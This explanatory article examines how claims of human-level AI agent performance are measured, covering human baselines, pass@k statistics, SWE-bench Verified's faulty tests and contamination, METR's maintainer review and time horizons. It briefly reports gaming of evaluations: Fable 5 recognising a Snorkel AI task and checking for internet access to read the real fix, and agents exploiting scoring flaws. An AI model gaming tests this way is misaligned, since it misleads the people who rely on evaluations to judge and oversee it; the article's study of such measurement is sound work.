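# Human-level performance by AI agents on coding and office tasks, and how it is measured

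## What "human-level" means and how people are measured

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code runner, a web browser or a file system. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question, an agent can open files, run commands, look at the results and carry on until it hands in a deliverable, meaning a finished piece of work such as a code change, spreadsheet, report or slide deck. Companies now give agents programming and office work that professionals used to do, and developers and commentators often describe the results as "human-level". The phrase has no agreed meaning, so what it means in each case depends on the tasks, how they were graded and which people, if any, the testers compared the agent with.

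In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick (2026) asked in November whether Claude Fable 5.2, a new model from Anthropic, had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mollick took AGI to mean an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do on a computer, and by that definition answered "almost". The definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. Mollick points out that it also leaves out most actual jobs, because computer work is only one part of them.

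The evidence was a set of trials that Mollick ran and judged alone. Given a single prompt for each task, the model made a video entirely in code and turned a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console with six games. When Mollick asked for a business that would earn $20,000 in a year, the model screened 22 ideas, chose a service telling equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce a first issue. Mollick stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business. Its website recreating W. H. Auden's 1941 literature course was accurate but joyless. The model identified none of the faults by itself, but fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

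Mollick calls this profile "Jagged AGI". Dafoe and co-authors at Google DeepMind use "jagged" for models that reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Willison (2025) reproduces a passage from April 2025 in which Mollick already applied "Jagged AGI" to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, much weaker models that were unreliable in cruder ways. Because the term fits both generations, it is little use for measuring the difference between them. The 2026 essay also uses a different human comparison in each trial: an expert making a film in code, a team of MBA students at the end of a semester, and the months of human work that the Auden site might have taken. Nobody did the same tasks alongside the model, and Mollick knew whose work he was judging. The essay is therefore weak evidence about "most human experts", though it is good evidence of what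 an experienced user can now get from an agent.

### The parts of a test

A model by itself only produces output, so an agent also needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools and instructions, carries out its commands and sets limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and the harness together.

The same model can score very differently depending on its harness and instructions. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build working agents for simulated business customers, and ran some of the models in more than one harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 45% in the researchers' harness. GPT-5.5 scored 22% in OpenAI's Codex and 10% in the researchers' harness. However, the companies' harnesses also used two to three times as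 many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. When the researchers dropped the instruction to optimise against a self-made test, Opus 5 used about the same number of tokens in both harnesses and scored slightly higher in the researchers' harness (55.7%) than in Claude Code (51.7%).

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer to test the whole system because that is what people will use. They concede that this is odd, since it resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

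A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the results. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harder Than the Task* that many benchmarks also give the agent its goal, the information it needs and the authority to act. A workplace often provides none of these.

The grader that marks the work may be a program, such as a suite of automated tests, or a person or another AI model working from a rubric, which is a checklist of requirements. Programs are fast and give the same verdict every time, but they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. AI graders handle free-form work better, but testers need to calibrate them against human graders. Human experts set the standard for the other two and cost the most. Any grader should check the outcome and not only the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the grader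 should check whether the database contains a reservation.

### What the claim leaves to settle

Testing a claim like Mollick's requires specifying five things: which people the agent is compared with, which tasks it must do, what counts as success, how reliably it must succeed, and how much time and money it may use.

"Most human experts" is a demanding comparison group. Burnell and colleagues propose a wider one, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would report the percentage of that sample that a system outperforms. A system could beat the median adult on all ten of the mental faculties in their scheme and still do worse at accounting than any working accountant. An accounting agent could show the reverse pattern, and either system could be called "human-level" depending on the people and tasks used for comparison.

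In 2015, researchers announced that their image classifier was the first to surpass human-level performance on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. According to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the 5.1% human error rate used in that comparison came from a single annotator, who had trained on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. Removing the dog categories alone brings the best human labeller's error below 1.3%, which suggests that unfamiliarity with breeds caused much of the measured human error.

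The choice of tasks can reverse a result even when the model and the people stay the same. Srivastava and colleagues had two people attempt each of their seven tasks, which involved building agents. When the task was to build an agent that checks supplier invoices, both people scored 0.99 out of 1 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.72. When it was to build an agent that makes slide decks, the model scored 0.70, higher than both people.

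Success on a benchmark means whatever the grader accepts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passes any agent that leaves the booking database unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Graders also sometimes reject good solutions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Testing people with the same grader cancels out such faults only if people and agents run into them equally often.

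Time and cost matter for both the agent and the person it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a coding bug in a minute is far more useful than one that needs six hours, though both count as correct. Testers can often raise an agent's score by allowing it more tokens or attempts, so a score is hard to compare with a professional's hourly fee unless the agent's budget is also reported.

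### Success once and success every time

An agent's results vary from run to run, and researchers use three measures to describe this. Pass@1 is the average share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt, pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k.

If an agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and in all k attempts with probability p^k. Averaging these probabilities over a benchmark's tasks gives its pass@k and pass^k, respectively. An agent with an 80% chance on every task has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and a pass^3 of 0.8³, or 51.2%. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 80% on both.

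| Agent | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| Certain on half the tasks, 60% chance on the others | 80% | 96.8% | 60.8% |
| Certain on 80% of tasks, no chance on the others | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Real agents fall between the extremes. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated office days, reports that its best agent completed 68.2% of tasks on a single run, 84.0% at least once in three runs, and 50.0% on all three. If the agent had a 68.2% chance of success on every task, the last two figures would have been about 97% and 32%. Its failures were therefore partly random and partly tied to particular tasks. An employer can stop assigning tasks that an agent always fails, but can catch occasional failures only by checking all of its work.

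Anthropic recommends pass@k where one working solution is enough and pass^k where customers expect the same quality every time. Using pass@k this way requires someone to be able to tell which of the k attempts worked. Automated tests can do that for a bug fix, but if an agent writes three conflicting tax memos, a person has to read all three to tell which is right.

When each person attempts a task once, the fair comparison is with the agent's pass@1, its success rate on a single attempt. Using the agent's best result from several attempts gives it an unfair advantage. Pass^k, the probability of succeeding on all k attempts, is harder to measure for people because they remember the solutions to tasks they have already solved. Claims that an agent is as reliable as a person therefore rest on less evidence than claims that it is as capable.

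### Kinds of human comparison

The most direct way to compare agents with people is to give people the same tasks, time them and apply the same grader. Their result is the human baseline. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop-software tasks, has such a baseline. An agent that scores higher has outperformed those particular people on those tasks, under those conditions. The human baseline is seldom 100%. On Srivastava and colleagues' hardest task, a banking assistant, the two people scored 0.09 and 0.21, so an agent that scored 0.2 would nearly match the better person. On the invoice task, an agent that scored 0.9 would fall short of both people.

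Testers can also show experts two deliverables for the same brief, one from a person and one from an agent, and ask them to pick the better one without knowing which is which. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional documents, works this way. Leaving ties aside, parity, the score to expect from an equally good human under the same grading, is 50%. A higher win rate shows that experts prefer the agent's deliverables, but not whether either deliverable was fit to use. An expert who skims may favor a polished layout over correct figures. In a win rate, a narrow loss and a ruinous error also count the same.

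Another approach gives the agent a brief that a client has already paid a professional to complete. Reviewers then judge whether the agent's deliverable is at least as good as the professional's. If it is, that comes close to showing that the client could have bought the agent's work instead. But the comparison is with one person's work on one occasion, which may have been excellent or hurried. A second competent professional would not always match it, so a fair target is again below 100%.

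Employers can write a rubric of what they would require from a staff member and grade the agent against it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has applied an employee standard to its own assignments. Meeting the rubric shows that the work includes what the employer thought to ask for. Unless staff do the same assignments under the same rubric, the human level is the employer's estimate, and employers may be stricter or more lenient when writing a rubric than when judging a colleague's actual draft.

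Many coding benchmarks test no people and rely on a reference solution, a known answer that passes the grader. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, the reference is the fix that the project's own developers accepted. As Anthropic explains, a reference solution proves that a task is solvable and that the grader is set up properly. It doesn't show what share of programmers would pass with the same instructions, tools and time. An agent that scores 90% on such a benchmark has solved many problems that people once solved, but its score can't be compared with a human score because nobody has measured one.

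### What a sound human baseline requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should report when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological abilities, and most of it applies to office work too. A report with a human baseline should describe the people and how the testers recruited them, give their performance statistics, and explain how the human test differed from the AI test. It should also state how the testers elicited the people's performance, including time, resources and motivation. A report without a baseline should explain why one was inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of comparison. The paper repeats a complaint made earlier in 2025 by Wei and others that developers claim results "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise.

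Burnell and colleagues add that people and systems should get the same instructions, response format and access to tools. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such conditions matter by having 153 people answer questions about images. People were right 66.9% of the time when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% of the time when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models tested on the same items, 13 scored higher than people who had the brief glimpse, but only 6 scored higher than people who had unlimited time. On a subset of items, human accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower when people chose from the original two to five options instead of just two. Office tasks have similar conditions, such as whether the person may search the web, use familiar software or ask a colleague.

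Testing people and machines under unequal conditions can also create an apparent difference between them. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) repeated an object-recognition experiment under more equal conditions, and the previously reported difference disappeared. The risk is greater when the human scores are borrowed from other studies. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark of behavioural experiments, takes nearly all its human figures from published studies of somewhat different tasks. Its developers acknowledge that their visual-recognition images are probably easier than the photographs in the original study, which would make the agents look better than they should.

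*H-ARC* (2024), which covers a benchmark of abstract puzzles, is an example of thorough reporting. The researchers used an online crowd-work platform to recruit 784 people for one set of 400 puzzles and 948 for another. On average, ten to twelve people attempted each puzzle. Each participant received $10, plus $1 for solving a randomly chosen puzzle and explaining the solution adequately. Readers can therefore judge the baseline as the performance of paid crowd workers with a modest incentive.

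Baselines for agent tasks usually include far fewer people, because each attempt may take a professional hours. Srivastava and colleagues matched conditions fairly carefully. Their participants could question the same simulated customer as the agent, worked in the same environment under a soft four-hour limit, and faced the same grader. But only two people attempted each task, and in six of the seven tasks their scores differed from each other by more than the human average differed from the model's. The researchers counted only the model's successful builds, which favours the model. They also let participants use an AI coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, so the study compares Opus 4.8 alone with people using Opus 4.8. Such specialists may work that way in 2026, but the comparison does not measure unaided human ability.

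The share of benchmarks with a human baseline varies between surveys. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers with a human baseline and 305 without. Kang and colleagues found none in 52 of 101 reports on visual benchmarks. Another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people it was based on, and only one of the 101 stated a time limit. Srivastava and colleagues call non-AI baselines rare in agent benchmarks and cite Zhu and colleagues, who found that six of ten popular agent benchmarks reported some human result. SWE-bench Verified, τ-bench and two others did not. Zhu and colleagues checked only whether a result existed, and the quality of these results varies. MLE-bench, for instance, takes its human scores from past entries in public data-science competitions, whose entrants chose to take part.

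These gaps weaken claims that models fall short of people as much as claims that models surpass them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concluded that nobody had real evidence of superhuman language understanding in the models of the day. It added that, without properly designed tests, nobody could claim that people were still better.

Companies that use agents often have no better standard of comparison. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 39% of teams compared their agents with an alternative such as existing software or people doing the work, and 26% reported that no meaningful baseline existed. Interviews showed that even where a baseline exists, it is hard to compare with the agent alone because it is often a mixture of human procedures, old software and document systems.

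## Fixing software bugs: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems, mostly bugs, from real open-source software projects. An agent receives a description of one problem and a copy of the code, and must change the code to fix it. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and AI companies soon quoted a score on it whenever they launched a major model. In June 2026, according to R&D World (2026), Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. Although the benchmark has no human score, Stanford's 2026 AI Index compares the models' scores with a "human baseline".

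### One task from start to finish

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and track known problems, called issues. A programmer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the project. For the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, researchers collected resolved issues from 12 projects written in Python, and the pull request that resolved each one.

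OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The report contained a few lines of code that reproduced the crash, the line of SymPy that failed, and the error message. The failing line used the variable `kern`, which had no value yet.

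The agent gets the text of the issue and SymPy's code from before the fix. It can search the files and run the example to reproduce the crash. It then edits the code, for instance so that the failing line runs only when `kern` has a value, and submits the edit. It doesn't see the developers' fix or the tests that will be used to grade its edit.

A program then applies the edit and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests come from the original pull request and fail on the old code. In this task, a new line in these tests checks that `kernS` turns the user's text into the formula 2x/(x−1). The pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass afterwards, which guards against edits that fix the bug but break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

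This kind of grading lets the agent solve the problem in its own way. But nobody reads the code, so a pass means only that no test failed. The new line in the SymPy task checks only the formula in the issue. An edit that worked for that formula but failed on similar ones could still get full credit.

### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

Many tests in the original SWE-bench were so strict that they rejected valid solutions. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they were missing something. After discussing it, the developers decided to phase out the setting and warn anyone who used it. The hidden test passes only if the code gives that warning in the developers' exact words. The agent never sees the discussion, so it fails the test even if it repairs the setting sensibly.

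OpenAI worked with 93 developers experienced in Python to remove such tasks. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, rating from 0 to 3 how badly the issue was underspecified and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings and dropped any task rated 2 or higher on either measure, along with tasks that had other serious faults. This removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI then kept as many of the longest remaining tasks as it could and filled the other places in the benchmark at random.

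After the screening, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 33.2% of the tasks with its best open-source harness, up from 16% of the original set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the gain did not come only from a larger share of easy tasks.

The developers also estimated how long each fix would take. They put 196 of the 500 tasks at under 15 minutes, 259 at 15 minutes to an hour, and 45 at more than an hour. They made these estimates after looking at the tasks, and nobody was timed doing the work. They also assumed an engineer who can find the solution. OpenAI expected that a typical engineer would not solve every task, but did not test how many one would solve.

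### The "human baseline" in Stanford's AI Index

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives as its first takeaway that AI progress is accelerating. As part of the evidence, it states that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose in a single year from 60% to "near 100% of meeting the human baseline".

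Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the chapter behind that claim, explains the unit. The Index team expresses each year's best model score as a percentage of the benchmark's "established human baseline", so 105% means a score 5% above that baseline. The chapter shows the baseline for some benchmarks. For example, its chart for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a line at 81.2% for expert human validators. The SWE-bench chart has no such line, and the text beside it doesn't mention any people attempting the tasks.

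The chapter's raw scores make the claim harder to interpret. The best result in its SWE-bench chart, from February 2026, is 76.8%. That is close to 100% of the human baseline only if the baseline is near 80%, and the chapter's discussion of SWE-bench gives no such figure. One could instead set the baseline at 100%, because human developers fixed all of these problems, but then 76.8% is well below it.

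Elsewhere the chapter omits the words "human baseline" and describes a rise from about 60% to close to 100%, which readers could easily mistake for the share of bugs fixed. The same paragraph states that the models are still below the baseline. The Index is therefore good evidence of fast improvement on this benchmark, but it doesn't show that agents fix bugs about as well as people. Showing that would require measuring engineers on the same tasks, and they would probably fail some of the hidden tests too.

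### Faulty tests

By early 2026 the best scores had almost stopped rising, increasing from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) examined whether the models were responsible for the remaining failures, using 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they found.

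They judged 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%) to be extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person because of how the task was written or tested. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. The tests for one task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, load a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that gives the function a different name fails before the tests start.

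In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the benchmark's description includes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed on the other two.

OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If they were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. On a full run, Fable 5's score of 95.0% means 25 failures, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have passed some of them by guessing the name a test expects, which a model can sometimes do from a project's conventions, but it may also have seen the answers.

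### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified because the issues, fixes and tests have been public for years, and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI first noticed it in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new setting called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1 and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

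To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 could see the answers and change its approach over 15 turns. A second model judged how much the tested model revealed, and OpenAI also checked for cases in which GPT-5 had given the answer away.

All three models could reproduce some of the material. Another Django task concerns a bug with usernames that end in a line break. The developers fixed it by changing the end of a search pattern from `$` to `\Z`. Gemini produced details of the description and the corrected pattern, with the right line numbers, from the task's ID alone. Claude quoted word for word a programmer's comment from a change to Astropy, an astronomy library.

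OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. The examples leave little doubt that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model remembered or how many points this added, so nobody can correct the scores for it. A model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out, but an engineer who had already read the fixes would be no use for a human baseline, and the same objection applies to the models. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page of results and notes, *SWE-bench Verified*.

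Agents with internet access can also look for the answer during the test. Snorkel AI's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) describes a run in which Fable 5 recognised its task as a change that the developers of the photo program Immich had already made, then checked whether it could get online to read their version. Snorkel AI allows internet access because setting up software often requires it. It had at first found signs of such cheating in fewer than 1% of runs, but it tightened the restrictions after testing Fable 5.

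### Would the maintainers accept the change?

A change that passes the tests still needs a maintainer's approval to be merged into a real project. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how often maintainers would approve such changes. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, including 265 that had passed the hidden tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

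The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, much as they normally do, and either accepted it or asked for revisions. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. To find out how strict they were, METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these.

METR treated that 68% as human-level performance, so a model gets an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its changes. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the automated test scores. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

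The human result is also the strongest argument in the agents' favour. Maintainers rejected about a third of the fixes that their own projects had once accepted, so nobody should expect an agent to get 100%. With only 47 human fixes, the true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be anywhere between about 55% and 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Human developers could also usually revise their fixes after reviewers commented, while the agents had a single attempt. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

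Another defence is that many of the objections were about code quality, such as wordiness or not following the project's conventions. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of these problems and does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. But The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that many other rejected changes had functional errors and did not fix the underlying problem.

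METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard. Relative to the human fixes, the models' scores were again roughly half their automated test scores, so maintainers' objections to minor flaws explain little of the gap.

METR's study and OpenAI's audit differ on how often the tests reject correct solutions. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected solution in only one task. OpenAI found tests that reject correct solutions in dozens of tasks. The samples differ, since OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and METR's sample covers three projects. The standards also differ, because a maintainer might refuse a change that does what the issue asks.

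The finding that half would be rejected covers models released up to September 2025, and newer ones may do better. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was already in code quality. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant among models that were the best available at release. METR sees the gap between test scores and acceptance as one reason to be slightly less surprised that AI tools slowed down experienced developers in its early 2025 trial.

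Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has since built a benchmark around whether maintainers would accept a change. *FrontierCode* (2026), by the software company Hyrax, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score on the benchmark's hardest tasks in June 2026, at 13.4%. Hyrax takes this to mean that maintainers would reject the other 86.6%. How far this score falls below human work depends on how many human changes would pass the same review. In METR's study, maintainers accepted 68% of human changes, and those fixes were small, averaging about 17 changed lines.

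### SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a different set of projects and uses the same kind of hidden tests. OpenAI's probes had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months, starting well before OpenAI's recommendation.

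OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these, with a researcher making the final decision, and counted 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

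Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro raise scores. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. An 80% score on such a benchmark could therefore understate or overstate how much of a model's work is correct. The newest models may never get a SWE-bench Pro score. In mid-September, Morph, a company that sells coding tools, found no results for Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

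Terminal-Bench tests a wider range of technical work. The agent types instructions to the computer on a command line to do tasks such as compiling a program, training a small model or setting up a server. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some had relied on outside software that later changed, some allowed too little time or computing power, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests.

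Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, an independent testing firm's ranking, puts Claude Fable 5.1 first with 91.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 89.9%. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, another firm's ranking from 1 October 2026, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 87.3% and Fable 5.1 fourth with 85.0%. In Vals AI's tests, Opus 5.5 cost $0.50 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $3.07. Differences in score this small can come from the harness. On the benchmark's official ranking, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the harness Vals AI used. The leading models now score so close to the maximum, and to each other, that version 2.1 is little help in telling which is best.

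The developers responded with a harder version, Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has 74 tasks in seven domains. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score at launch, 34.4%. Claude Opus 5 later reached 43.5%, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The table shows two Anthropic models from mid-2026 on five coding benchmarks. The FrontierCode figures come from CodingFleet, a software vendor that reproduced Anthropic's launch table.

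| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 95.0% | R&D World |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7% | 84.3% | R&D World |
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 80.0% | R&D World |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 21.1% | 33.8% | Terminal-Bench |
| FrontierCode, hardest tasks | 13.4% | 29.3% | CodingFleet |

Fable 5 looks nearly perfect at programming if judged only by the first row, and unreliable if judged only by the last. The tasks in the last two rows are harder, and FrontierCode also has stricter criteria for counting a task as finished.

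### Working with a simulated user

All of these benchmarks give the agent its full instructions at the start, but people who program with an agent usually begin with a rough request, look at the result, and then correct it or ask for more. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this process in *SWE-Together* by turning 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions between real users and coding agents into tasks that another agent could repeat.

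An AI model plays the user. It has information about what the original user wanted and when that person stepped in, and after each of the agent's turns it either sends a message or stays silent. Four people compared simulated sessions with real ones and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second AI model grades the final code against the same rubric for every agent, and a score of at least 0.85 out of 1 counts as a pass.

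Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the seven models tested, passing 63% of the tasks on a single attempt and 52% on both of two attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 58% on a single attempt and took less than half as long. Wu and colleagues also counted how often the simulated user had to correct the agent, with a mild hint counting as a fifth of a correction. Opus 4.8 needed 1.38 corrections per task, and MiniMax-2.7, the weakest model, needed 2.17. This count is useful to an employer because two agents that finish the same work can take up very different amounts of a colleague's time.

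On the 93 tasks where the researchers could recover the code from the original sessions, that code passed 78% of the time under the same rubric, 15 points above the best agent. The 78% is not a human baseline, because Wu and colleagues had excluded sessions in which the user wrote most of the final code. It mainly reflects earlier agents working under a real person's direction. It is also too low, because about 35% of the requirements that the original code missed were things like explaining a change to the user, which code alone cannot satisfy.

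The simulated user cannot interrupt an agent mid-turn, edit a file or look at the screen. The researchers kept only sessions with a clear goal and a result they could check, which were fewer than 1% of the original set. They acknowledge that ambiguous and open-ended requests are poorly covered.

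## How long a task can be: METR's time horizon

Scores on different coding benchmarks are hard to compare because some sets of tasks are much harder than others. METR therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A review of that work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, and says the horizon doubles about every seven months. The chart of these results became well known outside AI research. Nguyen and Fithian observe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that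 it helped build support for slowing AI development.

### From human times to a success curve

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Typical tasks include writing a function or training a classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result, much as hidden tests do in SWE-bench Verified.

METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. The workers are professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to METR's guide to the method, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task typically gets about four human attempts.

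A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, counting only successful attempts. If one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. A single very slow attempt affects the geometric mean less than it would the ordinary average.

Each agent attempts each task six times, starting afresh every time. METR checks the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and for agents that ran short of tokens. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

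p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, increasing the task length from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as increasing it from eight hours to 16.

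Suppose an agent has a horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6. At eight hours, its odds of success are 1 to 1. Each time the task's length halves, the odds rise by a factor of exp(0.6), or about 1.82. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which takes ln(4)/0.6, or 2.31, halvings. The 80% horizon is therefore 8/2^2.31, or about 1.6 hours. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, which takes 7.66 halvings, so the 99% horizon is about 2.4 minutes.

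| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 20% |

The slope in this example is close to the one implied by METR's original results for GPT-5, which is just under 0.6. On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes those results as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. An agent with the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve would be less dependable on short tasks. With a slope of 0.4 and an eight-hour 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 43 minutes.

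The 99% figure is calculated from the formula and would be very hard to confirm. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the short tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would never reach 99% on them.

The formula also fits short tasks poorly. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the straight-line relation between difficulty and log time with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between two and 30 minutes of human time, but increases steadily at most other lengths. An agent whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

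### Why an eight-hour horizon is not a day's work

An eight-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs for a task. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for eight hours.

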